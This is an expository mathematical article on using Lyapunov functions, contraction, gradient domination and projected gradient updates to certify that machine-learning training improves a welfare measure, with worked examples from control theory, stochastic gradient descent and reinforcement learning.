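# Lyapunov certificates for policy updates in machine learning

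## Lyapunov functions, contraction and the two systems they can describe

In control theory, the mathematics of steering systems that change over time, a Lyapunov function assigns a number to each state of a system. The number is zero at the state the designer wants to reach and positive everywhere else, and it falls as the system moves. The designer can therefore show where the system will end up by checking that the number falls at each step, which is much easier than working out the system's whole future. A machine-learning model also changes step by step during training, so a Lyapunov function might certify that training brings the model closer to behaviour that is good for the people it affects.

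A policy is the rule by which an agent, such as a robot or a chatbot, chooses its actions or outputs. The rule is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a list of adjustable numbers, the parameters θ. Each training update changes the parameters from θ to θ + Δ. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and the trainer updates θ to make high-reward actions more likely.

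### A number that falls at every step

Suppose a system moves in discrete steps, xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ), and stays at its target, x = 0, once it gets there. Bof, Carli and Schenato (2018), in *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems*, call a continuous function V a Lyapunov function if V(0) = 0, V(x) > 0 for every other x, and V(f(x)) ≤ V(x). If such a function exists, the target is stable, meaning that a run stays within any chosen distance of the target if it starts close enough. If V strictly decreases everywhere except at the target, runs that start nearby also converge to it. Proving convergence from every starting point also requires V to grow without limit far from the target.

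The states with V at or below some level β surround the target, and a run that starts among them stays among them because V never rises. For convergence, V keeps falling and cannot go below zero, so it must approach a limit. Suppose that limit is above zero. Because f and V are continuous, the one-step drop in V has a positive minimum over the states where V is near the limit. Once V is close enough to the limit, one more drop of that size would take it below the limit, which is a contradiction, so the limit must be zero.

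Continuity matters here because a quantity can keep decreasing without approaching zero. The sequence 1 + 1/t, for example, decreases forever but never gets below 1. Another decrease in V is therefore weak evidence that a process is headed for zero, and a guarantee on the size of each decrease is much stronger evidence. The system xₜ₊₁ = 0.9xₜ has such a guarantee, since V = x² shrinks to 81% of its value at every step.

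For linear systems, xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ, finding V is routine. One picks a positive definite matrix Q, solves AᵀPA − P = −Q for P, and takes V = xᵀPx. This works exactly when every eigenvalue of A is below 1 in absolute value. Nonlinear systems have no such general method. Bof and colleagues prove a converse theorem, that if runs approach the target exponentially fast, a Lyapunov function exists near it. But the function in their proof is a sum of squared distances to the target over the next N steps of the run, so writing it down requires already knowing how the run behaves, which is what one wanted the function to establish.

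### What moves: the agent or the policy

A Lyapunov function is defined for a particular system, and a learned policy is part of two. In the first, the policy is fixed and the agent's state s changes, for instance the angle and speed of a pendulum, so a Lyapunov function V(s) is a certificate over states. In the second, training changes the policy's parameters θ, and V(θ) is a certificate over parameters. The literature on learning and control often conflates the two.

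| | Certificate over states | Certificate over parameters |
|---|---|---|
| What moves | the agent's situation s | the policy's parameters θ |
| What stays fixed | the policy | the training procedure |
| One step | one moment of acting | one update |
| Target | a situation, such as a pendulum standing upright | a policy with the best results |
| What a falling V proves | this policy brings the agent to the target | training brings the policy to the target |

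A Lyapunov certificate for an agent's behaviour does not imply one for its parameter updates, or vice versa. Take an agent whose state is a single number s with target 0, and whose policy has one parameter θ, so that sₜ₊₁ = (1.2 − θ)sₜ. For any fixed θ between 0.2 and 2.2, the factor 1.2 − θ is smaller than 1 in size, and V(s) = s² certifies the agent's behaviour. The best value is θ = 1.2, which brings s to 0 in one step. Now suppose training starts at θ = 0 and each update closes a tenth of the remaining distance to 1.2. The function (θ − 1.2)² falls by 19% with every update, so it is a valid certificate for the parameter updates. Yet the first two policies, θ = 0 and θ = 0.12, multiply s by 1.2 and 1.08 per step, so under both of them the agent moves away from its target.

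The reverse happens too. A trainer who starts at θ = 0.3 and adds 0.1 at each update produces nineteen policies in a row with a valid certificate over states, but every update after the ninth makes the policy worse.

Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine (2021), in *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control*, apply contraction theory to both systems, with examples that include gradient descent and the motion of a mechanical system. Their guarantees for controllers that contain neural networks, however, concern the machine. Tsukamoto et al. treat the trained network's error as an outside disturbance and bound how far the machine strays from its intended path. In the long run, this bound is proportional to the learning error, but the guarantees don't establish whether training will make that error small.

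Whether training serves people is a question about the second system, where the natural function to track is the welfare gap. Let W(θ) measure how good the policy's results are for the people affected. (How to combine many people's interests into one number, and how to measure it, is a separate problem.) Let W* be the highest value that any available policy attains. The welfare gap is V(θ) = W* − W(θ), which is never negative and is zero only for the best policies. More than one parameter value can reach zero, since different parameters can produce identical behaviour. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes θ but not the policy's behaviour. The target is therefore a set of parameter values, and Lyapunov theory has versions for sets as well as for single points.

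W* is usually unknown. We can still judge a single update, because V(θ) − V(θ + Δ) equals W(θ + Δ) − W(θ), so W* cancels out. But if the guarantee is that each update removes some percentage of the gap, we can't calculate how much improvement that requires without knowing W*.

### A number that the trainer can make fall

So far the system has run by itself. When a trainer intervenes, the matching notion is the control Lyapunov function, a function V that some available control can decrease from every state except the target. In discrete time, with xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ), for each x other than the target there is a control u such that V(f(x, u)) < V(x). The definition does not specify which control this is.

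The classical theorems fill that gap for continuous time and for systems that are "affine in the control", meaning that their rate of change is f(x) + u·g(x), where f is the drift, g is a push, and the controller sets the push's strength u. In 1983 Zvi Artstein proved that if such a system has a smooth control Lyapunov function, then some feedback rule u = k(x), smooth everywhere except perhaps at the target, brings it to the target from any start. The converse also holds. So if every state has some choice of u that helps, a single well-behaved rule can make all of those choices.

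Artstein's proof did not produce the rule. Sontag (1989), in *A 'universal' construction of Artstein's theorem on nonlinear stabilization*, supplied it. Let a be the rate at which V changes under the drift alone, and b the extra change per unit of control. That V is a control Lyapunov function means exactly this: wherever b = 0, so that the control has no effect on V, a is already negative. Sontag's formula for a single control is

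u = −(a + √(a² + b⁴)) / b, with u = 0 where b = 0.

Under this rule, V changes at the rate a + ub = −√(a² + b⁴), which is negative everywhere except at the target. If small controls are enough to decrease V near the target, the rule is also continuous there. Later researchers extended the formula to bounded controls, systems with unknown constants and random systems, according to *From Sontag's to Cardano-Lyapunov Formula for Systems Not Affine in the Control* (2024).

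A system may be able to reach its target without having a smooth control Lyapunov function, meaning a smooth function that the controller can keep decreasing until the system arrives. Sontag's *Stability and Stabilization* gives the example of a shopping cart that can roll and turn but cannot slide sideways. The cart can reach any position, but no continuous rule brings it to a given target from every starting position, because somewhere the rule must switch abruptly between turning left and turning right. Artstein's theorem then implies that the cart has no smooth control Lyapunov function.

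Training is simpler than the cart in that the trainer can move θ in any direction and the parameters have no drift of their own. With a = 0, Sontag's formula for several controls reduces to u = −∇V, which is gradient descent on V, and V falls at a rate equal to the squared length of its gradient. V is a control Lyapunov function here only if its gradient is nonzero everywhere except at the target. In real training, though, updates are finite jumps, and one that goes too far along −∇V can raise V. The trainer must also know the gradient, which for the welfare gap means knowing how people's welfare responds to every parameter.

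### Decrease on average

Trainers work from random samples of data, so the same θ can lead to many different next values of V. The usual guarantee is therefore about the mean. The expected-decrease condition is

E[Vₜ₊₁ given everything up to step t] ≤ (1 − α)Vₜ + c,

with α between 0 and 1 and c ≥ 0. Here α is the share of the gap that an update removes on average, and c is the most that noise and error put back.

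Applying the condition repeatedly gives a bound for a whole run. After one step the mean of V is at most (1 − α)V₀ + c, and after two it is at most (1 − α)²V₀ + (1 − α)c + c. After t steps the terms in c add up to c(1 + (1 − α) + … + (1 − α)ᵗ⁻¹), which is at most c/α because the geometric series never exceeds 1/α. The mean of V after t steps is therefore at most (1 − α)ᵗV₀ + c/α. As t grows, the first term shrinks toward zero and the second, the error floor, remains.

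With α = 0.1, c = 0.5 and V₀ = 20 the floor is 5:

| Updates | (1 − α)ᵗV₀ + c/α | Same bound with the series summed exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0 | 20.0 |
| 10 | 12.0 | 10.2 |
| 20 | 7.4 | 6.8 |
| 50 | 5.1 | 5.1 |

At V = 5 the condition allows the mean of V to stay the same after the next update, since 0.9 × 5 + 0.5 = 5. At V = 2 it allows the mean to rise to 2.3, and at V = 0, where the policy is perfect, it allows a rise to 0.5. A particular run may get below 5, but the condition does not guarantee it.

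The theory of Markov chains (random processes whose next state depends only on the present one) has a similar condition, the Foster–Lyapunov drift condition, in which the constant c applies only inside a small set of states. The mean of V falls everywhere outside that set, so the process keeps returning to low values of V. Its distribution converges to a fixed one at a geometric rate, although the process itself keeps fluctuating. *Stochastic Methods in Variational Inequalities* (2023) applies the condition to stochastic algorithms for a family of problems that includes optimisation.

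A condition that holds only in expectation still allows large increases in a single step. At V = 20, the condition above requires a mean next value of at most 18.5. An update that leads to 15 nine times in ten and to 50 the tenth time meets it exactly, but that tenth time it multiplies the gap by 2.5. If the welfare gap measures harm to people, they would be most concerned about that increase. Markov's inequality gives some protection at any single moment. For example, a nonnegative quantity with mean 5 has at most a 10% chance of being 50 or more. The protection is much weaker over a long run, because the gap has many chances to become large.

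When c = 0, a much better bound holds because V is a nonnegative supermartingale, a quantity whose mean next value, given the past, is never above its present value. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that the chance of such a quantity ever reaching k times its starting value is at most 1/k. *SCARCE* (2026) proves this by freezing the process when it first reaches kV₀. The frozen process still has a mean of at most V₀ at every time, and the runs that crossed stay at kV₀ or higher, so they can make up at most a fraction 1/k of the total. This is true for any time horizon, so the bound also covers runs of infinite length, as *Bits per Spike as a Betting Game* (2026) states explicitly. With V₀ = 20, for example, the chance that the gap ever reaches 100 is at most one in five.

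The same inequality can also bound individual runs, not just the mean. If c = 0, the rescaled quantity Vₜ/(1 − α)ᵗ is also a supermartingale, so with probability at least 90%, Vₜ stays below 10 × 20 × 0.9ᵗ throughout the run. This bound is about 1 after fifty updates.

When c > 0, the bound weakens as training goes on. Adding c to V for each remaining step again gives a supermartingale, so Ville's inequality bounds the chance of reaching a level L within T steps by (V₀ + cT)/L. For the numbers above, the chance of reaching 200 within a hundred updates is at most 35%. If c were zero, it would be at most 10% over any number of updates. All these run-level bounds also require the condition to hold given the run's past, whatever that past is. If the condition holds only on average over runs, the table above is still valid, but Ville's inequality does not apply.

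### Contraction between runs

A different kind of guarantee compares two runs and needs no target. Two copies of a system start at different points x₀ and y₀ and receive the same random draws, which in training means the same batches of data in the same order. The system is contracting if the distance between the copies shrinks on average by a fixed factor ρ < 1 at each step.

The definition assumes that both runs receive the same noise. Under xₜ₊₁ = 0.9xₜ + noise, the distance between two such runs shrinks by exactly 10% per step, because the noise cancels in the difference. If each run has its own independent noise with variance σ², the mean squared distance levels off at about 10.5σ², again an error floor. The stochastic theorems of Tsukamoto and colleagues cover this second case.

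*Perspectives on Contractivity in Control, Optimization, and Learning* (Davydov and Bullo, 2024) restates Banach's 1922 theorem that if each step of a system without noise multiplies the distance between any two states by at most a fixed ρ < 1, all runs converge exponentially fast to a single resting point. Gradient descent with a suitable step size contracts in this way on a strongly convex function, one that curves upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount. So does value iteration, a standard method for computing optimal decisions. In such systems, the distance between two runs is a Lyapunov function for the pair.

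The theorem guarantees a single resting point but doesn't guarantee that the point is good. For example, an update rule that moves θ halfway toward a fixed, terrible policy θ′ at each step is a contraction with ρ = 0.5, and every run converges to θ′ wherever it starts. If the rules of the system change over time, there may be no resting point at all. Tsukamoto and colleagues give the example of a system with rate of change −x + eᵗ, in which all runs draw together exponentially while each one goes to infinity.

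An innocent training procedure can do the same, as an example from performative prediction shows. This theory deals with models whose deployment changes the data, as when a published election forecast affects who votes. The usual remedy is retraining on the new data and deploying again. Under suitable assumptions on the loss, retraining converges to one stable model as long as the data respond weakly enough to the model. The proof in *Performative Prediction* (2023) uses Banach's theorem. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) constructed a problem in which the stable model is the worst one available.

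In their problem the data point is z = εθ, so ε measures how strongly the data depend on the model, and the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ². Take β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.8, and let θ range from −10 to 10. Retraining treats the present data as fixed and minimises the loss on them, so the new θ is 0.8 times the old one. The distance between any two runs therefore shrinks by 20% per round, and all runs converge to θ = 0. But the loss that the deployed model incurs once the data have responded is (0.5 − 0.8)θ² = −0.3θ², which is highest at θ = 0. If welfare is the negative of this loss, a trainer who starts at θ = 10 starts at the maximum welfare of 30, and retraining lowers it to 19.2, then to about 12.3, and so on towards 0.

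An earlier theorem that Miller and colleagues cite limits the distance between stable and optimal models, but the limit here is 16, which excludes nothing because every allowed θ is within 10 of zero. They find the same reversal whenever ε lies between γ/(2β) and γ/β, a range in which retraining provably converges. Widening the allowed range of θ makes the shortfall arbitrarily large. The process has a Lyapunov function in the full sense of the definition, θ², which falls by 36% per round as θ approaches zero, the worst model.

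## A gradient step on a known welfare function

In the retraining example, welfare fell along with the Lyapunov function. A trainer who knows the welfare function W can avoid this by using the welfare gap V as the Lyapunov function. The state is then the parameter vector θ, the control is the update Δ, and V must fall.

Control theorists have treated optimisation methods this way before. *An Optimal Control Theory for Accelerated Optimization* (Ross, 2019) starts from the equation ẋ = u, where x is the current guess at the solution and the control u is its rate of change. Steepest descent and Newton's method correspond to different choices of u. If u sets the acceleration of x instead, the same theory yields momentum methods, in which each step carries over part of the previous one. A later version, *On The Mathematics of the Natural Physics of Optimization* (Ross, 2026), derives the search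 direction from a set of allowed controls and a "search Lyapunov function". These derivations start from exact gradients, whereas a trainer takes finite steps along estimated gradients.

### Curvature and gradient domination

For a finite step, the trainer needs a limit on how fast the gradient can change. If the curvature of V is at most L, then for every θ and Δ

V(θ + Δ) ≤ V(θ) + ⟨∇V(θ), Δ⟩ + (L/2)‖Δ‖².

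The inner product ⟨∇V, Δ⟩, the sum of the products of matching coordinates, is how much V would change if its gradient stayed constant along the update. The last term is the most that curvature can add to that change, where ‖Δ‖ is the length of the update.

A bound on curvature shows that small steps along −∇V lower V. It doesn't show that V reaches zero, since the gradient might vanish at a poor policy. Gradient domination excludes that. It holds if there is some μ > 0 such that, for every θ,

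½‖∇V(θ)‖² ≥ μV(θ).

The gradient is then steep wherever the gap is large, and it can be zero only where V is zero. Optimisation researchers usually call this the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2026), in *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper*, trace it to three papers from 1963. Polyak used it to prove that gradient descent removes a fixed share of the gap at each step. Łojasiewicz showed that every real-analytic function satisfies an inequality of this type near its critical points, possibly with a different exponent. Leżański also discussed such a condition.

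Strong convexity implies gradient domination, but the converse is false. *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition* (Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt, 2016) gives the example x² + 3 sin²x, which is not convex but satisfies the condition with μ = 1/32. The condition also allows many best policies. On V(x, y) = x²/2, gradient descent shrinks x and never changes y, so two runs that start with different values of y end at different points. V still goes to zero in both runs, but they lack the contraction that Davydov and Bullo describe for strongly convex functions.

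The distance to the best policy can grow while V falls. In their 2026 retrospective, Karimi and colleagues construct a two-dimensional "toilet flush" function that satisfies gradient domination, although −∇V sometimes points away from the solution. Gradient descent on this function still converges at a fixed rate.

The paper also acknowledges that the condition is hard to verify, and that the sum of two functions that satisfy it may not satisfy it. The second limitation is awkward for welfare, which has to combine many people's interests. Suppose one person's gap is f(θ − π/2) and another's is f(θ + π/2), where f(x) = x² + 3 sin²x. Each gap satisfies gradient domination. Their sum is 2θ² + 6cos²θ plus a constant, and its gradient is zero at θ = 0, where the sum is about 2.4 above its minimum. That point is a peak, so any nudge sends the run into one of two equally deep valleys near θ = ±1.14.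 But if the trainer gives one person slightly more weight, one valley becomes shallower than the other, and gradient descent with small steps can get stuck there.

### Expected decrease, line by line

Suppose the trainer's estimate of the gradient is g = ∇V + b + n. The noise n has mean zero and mean squared length at most σ². The bias b is a systematic error of length at most B. The trainer makes the update Δ = −ηg with a step size η ≤ 1/L. The derivation below follows *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients* (Ajalloeian and Stich, 2020), which allows somewhat more general noise and bias.

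Putting the update into the curvature inequality gives

V(θ − ηg) ≤ V − η⟨∇V, g⟩ + (Lη²/2)‖g‖².

Now average over the noise with θ held fixed. The mean of g is ∇V + b, and the mean of ‖g‖² is at most ‖∇V + b‖² + σ². Writing V′ for the next value of V,

E[V′] ≤ V − η⟨∇V, ∇V + b⟩ + (Lη²/2)‖∇V + b‖² + Lη²σ²/2.

Because η ≤ 1/L, the factor Lη² in front of ‖∇V + b‖² is at most η, so

E[V′] ≤ V + (η/2)(‖∇V + b‖² − 2⟨∇V, ∇V + b⟩) + Lη²σ²/2.

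Multiplying out the bracket leaves ‖b‖² − ‖∇V‖², because the cross terms cancel. Since ‖b‖ ≤ B,

E[V′] ≤ V − (η/2)‖∇V‖² + ηB²/2 + Lη²σ²/2.

Gradient domination replaces ‖∇V‖² with something no larger, 2μV:

E[V′] ≤ (1 − ημ)V + ηB²/2 + Lη²σ²/2.

This is the expected-decrease condition with α = ημ and c = ηB²/2 + Lη²σ²/2. If the bounds on noise and bias hold at every θ, regardless of the run's history, then so does this condition, and Ville's inequality also applies to whole runs.

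With exact gradients and η = 1/L, the bound becomes V′ ≤ (1 − μ/L)V, which is Polyak's result. The guaranteed rate can be slow. For x² + 3 sin²x, the curvature is at most 8, so L = 8. With μ = 1/32, μ/L is 1/256, and each step is guaranteed to remove only about 0.4% of the gap.

### Noise, bias and the floor

Dividing c by α gives the error floor, B²/(2μ) + Lησ²/(2μ). With L = 10, μ = 1, σ² = 4 and η = 0.05, the noise part of the floor is 10 × 0.05 × 4/2 = 1. A bias of B = 2 adds 4/2 = 2, which brings the floor to 3. The following table gives values for other step sizes, and its last column counts the updates that halve the term (1 − α)ᵗV₀ in the bound for a whole run.

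| Step size η | Noise part | Bias part | Floor | Updates to halve (1 − α)ᵗV₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 14 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 2 | 2.2 | 69 |
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 2 | 2.02 | 693 |

Smaller steps shrink the part of the remaining gap caused by noise, but not the part caused by bias. Both the progress per update, ημV, and the damage from bias, ηB²/2, are proportional to η, so the gap at which they balance doesn't depend on η. The damage from noise is proportional to η², so it shrinks faster than the progress as η decreases. A trainer can also reduce noise by averaging over n times as many independent samples, which divides σ² by n. If the gradients are unbiased, a suitable schedule of shrinking steps removes the noise floor. Karimi and colleagues prove that under such a schedule, the mean gap after k updates is at most a constant divided by k.

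The bias part of the floor is exact in some cases. The function V = 5x² + y²/2 has L = 10 and μ = 1. Suppose the trainer's gradient is always too large by 2 in the y coordinate. Noiseless updates then converge to x = 0, y = −2, where the true gradient of −2 and the error of 2 cancel. The trainer's gradient estimate is zero there, so everything the trainer can observe indicates convergence, but V is 2, above its minimum of 0. Ajalloeian and Stich use the same cancellation to show that their bound on the gradient can't be improved in general.

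The noise part of the bound is much looser. On this function with η = 0.05, noise of variance 4 and no bias, the mean gap settles between 0.05 and 0.07, while the bound is 1. Ajalloeian and Stich note that an earlier analysis is better by a factor of L/μ for strongly convex functions.

They also tested the floor on a least-squares problem with ten parameters, adding a constant error of 0.001 or 0.1 to the gradient, with and without noise. The small error affected the final gap only when there was no noise, while the large error determined the floor, as the formula predicts.

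A bias that shrinks with the gradient is far less harmful. If ‖b‖² ≤ m‖∇V‖² for some m < 1, the rate falls from ημ to ημ(1 − m), but the bias adds nothing to the floor. One example is sending only the k largest of a gradient's d coordinates to reduce communication, for which m is at most 1 − k/d. Ajalloeian and Stich trained an image classifier, ResNet18, with only 1% of the coordinates in each update, and it reached the same training error as with full gradients, but more slowly. They used momentum, which their theorem doesn't cover. *A Guide Through the Zoo of Biased SGD* (2023) proves convergence under gradient domination with milder assumptions about the estimate. For welfare, constant bias is the bigger worry, because a measure that omits part of people's interests is still wrong at the best policy.

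Gradient domination also keeps a biased run from diverging, because the gradient grows with the gap until it exceeds any fixed bias. Ajalloeian and Stich give an example of how a run can diverge without it. Their function equals |x| for |x| > 1 and has a rounded bottom, so its slope is never more than 1. If the trainer's estimate is always 2 below the true slope, the estimate is −1 at every x > 1, so each update moves x further to the right and the gap grows without limit for any step size.

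### The smallest correction to a proposed update

A trainer often wants an update for some other reason, such as making a model faster or better at a particular task. Call the proposal Δ₀. To keep welfare improving at a set rate, the trainer can require that

⟨∇V, Δ⟩ ≤ −αV

and make the allowed update that is closest to Δ₀.

The updates that meet this condition fill a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. When ∇V is not zero, this region is closed, convex and not empty. The projection theorem, which *Efficiently solving the harmonic model predictive control formulation* (2022) states in full, then guarantees exactly one closest point. If Δ₀ already meets the condition, that point is Δ₀ itself. Otherwise the correction must lie along ∇V, since a change perpendicular to ∇V lengthens the correction without affecting the inner product. So write Δ = Δ₀ − λ∇V and choose λ so that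 the condition just holds:

⟨∇V, Δ₀⟩ − λ‖∇V‖² = −αV, which gives λ = (⟨∇V, Δ₀⟩ + αV)/‖∇V‖².

Both cases fit in one formula:

Δ = Δ₀ − [max(0, ⟨∇V, Δ₀⟩ + αV)/‖∇V‖²] ∇V.

By the theorem, Δ is the allowed point closest to Δ₀ if ⟨v − Δ, Δ₀ − Δ⟩ ≤ 0 for every allowed v. When a correction is necessary, the left side equals λ(⟨∇V, v⟩ + αV), which is never positive because v meets the condition.

Suppose ∇V = (3, 4), V = 10, α = 0.1 and Δ₀ = (1, −0.5). The required fall is αV = 1. The proposal gives ⟨∇V, Δ₀⟩ = 3 − 2 = 1, a rise of 1, so it misses the requirement by 2. Since ‖∇V‖² = 25, λ is 2/25 = 0.08, and the trainer subtracts 0.08 × (3, 4) = (0.24, 0.32). The corrected update is (0.76, −0.82), for which ⟨∇V, Δ⟩ = 2.28 − 3.28 = −1. Both coordinates keep their signs, but the first is smaller in magnitude and the second is larger.

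Control engineers have long used this construction. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) credits Freeman and Kokotović with the min-norm controller, which applies the smallest control that makes a Lyapunov function fall at the required rate. Computers have solved for such controllers 200 to 1,000 times per second on a walking robot and scale cars. Ross's 2019 paper poses the same problem for optimisation, with a formula of the same form.

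The meaning of "smallest" depends on how one measures an update. Ross measures size as ΔᵀMΔ, where M is a positive definite matrix, and the correction runs along M⁻¹∇V. If M weights a change in the second parameter four times as heavily as one in the first, the corrected update in the example becomes about (0.54, −0.65), with more of the correction in the first parameter. The choice of M matters a great deal for a neural network, because equally long changes in θ can affect the network's behaviour very differently.

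### What the linear condition misses

The condition above controls only the straight-line prediction. By the curvature inequality, the change in V is at most −1 + (L/2)‖Δ‖², and for the corrected update ‖Δ‖² = 0.5776 + 0.6724 = 1.25. With L = 1, the guaranteed fall is 1 − 0.625 = 0.375, compared with the intended 1. With L = 2, the bound allows V to rise by up to 0.25. The bound guarantees a fall only when L is below 1.6.

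L = 1 can only describe the curvature along this step. If the curvature were at most L everywhere, a step of −∇V/L would lower V by at least ‖∇V‖²/(2L). Since V can't fall below zero, ‖∇V‖² ≤ 2LV. *New Perspectives on the Polyak Stepsize* (Orabona and D'Orazio, 2025) calls this property self-boundedness. Here 25 ≤ 20L, so a bound that holds everywhere must be at least 1.25. The same inequality shows that μ is never greater than L.

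The linear condition also does not limit the size of an update. The proposal (40, −30) is perpendicular to ∇V, and the formula changes it only to (39.88, −30.16). With L = 2, curvature could raise V by about 2,500.

A trainer who knows L can include the curvature term in the condition and require ⟨∇V, Δ⟩ + (L/2)‖Δ‖² ≤ −αV. The allowed updates then form a ball centred on −∇V/L, with squared radius (‖∇V‖² − 2αLV)/L². In the example with L = 2, the centre is (−1.5, −2) and the radius is about 2.29. The closest allowed update to the proposal is about (0.46, −0.82), which guarantees that V falls by at least the required 1.

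The ball contains at least one update whenever ‖∇V‖² ≥ 2αLV, and gradient domination ensures this everywhere if α ≤ μ/L. At α = μ/L, the ball shrinks to the single point −∇V/L wherever gradient domination holds with equality, so the trainer must take the plain gradient step there. A slower rate, meaning a smaller α, leaves the trainer room to choose an update that also serves other aims.

Both corrections also assume that ∇V is exact. If the trainer's estimate is off by a vector of length B, the true ⟨∇V, Δ⟩ can exceed the computed value by as much as B‖Δ‖. For the update (0.76, −0.82) and B = 2, this error is about 2.2, which is larger than the intended decrease in V.

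### Where no update meets the condition

If ∇V = 0 while V > 0, then ⟨∇V, Δ⟩ = 0 for every Δ, and no update meets the condition. Near such a point, where the gradient is small but nonzero, an update that meets the condition must have length at least αV/‖∇V‖. With V = 10, α = 0.1 and ‖∇V‖ = 0.01, that length is 100, which is too far for the linear prediction to be reliable. Gradient domination prevents this because it guarantees V ≤ ‖∇V‖²/(2μ), so the shortest update that meets the condition has length at most α‖∇V‖/(2μ).

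Control engineers keep their programs solvable by adding a slack variable w, as in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020). In training, the condition becomes ⟨∇V, Δ⟩ ≤ −αV + w, and the trainer minimises ‖Δ − Δ₀‖² + pw² for some penalty p. The formula changes only in its denominator, from ‖∇V‖² to ‖∇V‖² + 1/p, which matches the explicit solution in *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021). With p = 1, the predicted fall in the example drops from 1 to 0.92. The program now always has a solution, but it no longer guarantees progress where the gradient is small or zero. At zero gradient, the correction vanishes and the proposal goes through unchanged. As the title of the 2020 paper indicates, a controller that combines the relaxed condition with a safety constraint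 can even settle at a point other than its target.

How often training reaches such points depends on the policy. For linear systems with quadratic costs, *Policy Gradient-based Algorithms for Continuous-time Linear Quadratic Control* (2020) uses gradient domination to find a step size that guarantees a sufficient decrease in cost. Because the cost also grows without limit as the controller approaches instability, a run that only lowers the cost never reaches an unstable controller. In this case, the certificate over parameters therefore preserves the certificate over states.

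Typical deep networks can't satisfy gradient domination everywhere because they have stationary points that are not optimal, as Karimi and colleagues wrote in 2016. In measurements reported in *Loss Landscape Characterization of Neural Networks without Over-Parametrization* (2024), μ would have to be as small as 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷ for the inequality to hold throughout training. Even with L = 1 and μ = 10⁻⁷, the bound would take about seven million updates to halve.

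The condition is more plausible locally. The same measurements gave larger values of μ near the end of training. *Glocal Smoothness* (2025) cites a proof that sufficiently wide networks satisfy the inequality around their starting point. *From Sublinear to Linear* (2025) derives it for finite-width networks in regions where the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that describes how updates change the network's outputs, meets a local condition. A local result certifies a run only if the run stays in the region. These results are also about a network's loss on its training data, so they would carry over to welfare only if that loss were the welfare gap.

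### What the trainer needs W* for

The condition that V merely not increase, ⟨∇V, Δ⟩ ≤ 0, doesn't require W*, because W* cancels out of any change in V. The correction with α = 0 removes only the part of the proposal that would lower welfare. In the example, it gives (0.88, −0.66). Some methods for fine-tuning language models use this kind of gradient projection. But ⟨∇V, Δ⟩ ≤ 0 allows V to stop falling at any level, and when the predicted change is zero, even slight curvature can make V rise.

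Requiring a fall of αV does involve W*. With Δ₀ = 0 and α = 1, the correction formula becomes the Polyak step, −(V/‖∇V‖²)∇V, which is sized to close the whole gap at once. Orabona and D'Orazio stress that on convex functions this rule attains good rates under several assumptions, without knowledge of L or μ. However, it requires the optimal value. *New Results on the Polyak Stepsize* (2025) gives convex feasibility problems as a case where that value is known. The goal in these problems is to find a point that satisfies several constraints at once, and the smallest possible violation is zero. The maximum of a welfare function is rarely so obvious.

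If the trainer's value for W* is 4 too low, the required fall in V reaches zero when the true gap is still 4, and below that gap the condition allows V to rise. If the value is too high, the condition still requires progress near the best policy, where the gradient is almost zero. For example, if V = θ²/2 and θ = 0.1, then V = 0.005 and the correct Polyak step halves θ. But if W* is 2 too high, the trainer computes a gap of 2.005 and a step of 20.05, which takes θ to −19.95 and V to 199. According to Orabona and D'Orazio, Polyak had already studied both cases for convex functions. The method converges to the set of points that attain the target if the target is too low, but if it is too high, only the best point of the run is sure to come near the optimum. Orabona and D'Orazio prove that such failures to converge do occur and aren't just a result of loose bounds.

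Several methods estimate the optimal value during the run. *Polyak Stepsize* (2025) reviews some that replace the optimal value with a bound on the attainable value. *Adaptive Polyak Stepsize with Level-value Adjustment for Distributed Optimization* (2026) describes a method that keeps a provisional target and, when a test detects that the target is wrong, moves it toward the best value in a recent window.

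An ordinary gradient step, −η∇V, doesn't depend on W* and still removes a share ημ of the gap, whatever the gap is. Corrected updates can avoid W* too. Since V is at most ‖∇V‖²/(2μ), the requirement ⟨∇V, Δ⟩ ≤ −(α/2μ)‖∇V‖² implies the original one and doesn't involve W*. In the example with μ = 1, the required fall rises from 1 to 1.25 and the corrected update is (0.73, −0.86). But the trainer must now know μ, and if the assumed value is too high, an update can pass the test and still miss the required rate.

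## Q-learning and policy gradients in small decision problems

The constants L and μ are usually impossible to verify for a neural network, but in a decision problem with only a few situations and actions, a theorist can compute every quantity and check whether standard training updates remove a fixed share of the gap.

The usual model is a Markov decision process with finite sets of states s and actions a. An agent that takes action a in state s receives a reward r(s, a) between 0 and 1 and moves to a next state s′ with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A reward k steps later is multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Let W be the expected sum of these discounted rewards, assuming that rewards measure the benefit to the people affected. With γ = 0.9, W is at most 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

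### The Bellman operator

A policy's action value Q(s, a) is the expected discounted total for an agent that takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. Let Q* be the table of action values for the best policy. An agent that knows Q* can act optimally by choosing the action with the highest value in each state. Q* solves the equation Q = H(Q), where the Bellman operator H turns any table Q into a new one:

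H(Q)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)].

Suppose two tables differ by at most d in every entry. Their highest values in any next state s′ then differ by at most d, and so do the averages of these values. When H is applied to both tables, the rewards cancel, so the new tables differ by at most γd. H therefore contracts by the factor γ in the maximum norm ‖·‖∞, the size of a table's largest entry. By Banach's theorem, Q* is its only fixed point. Value iteration repeatedly replaces Q with H(Q), so ‖Q − Q*‖∞ is a Lyapunov function for it. With γ = 0.9, this error falls by at least 10% per step.

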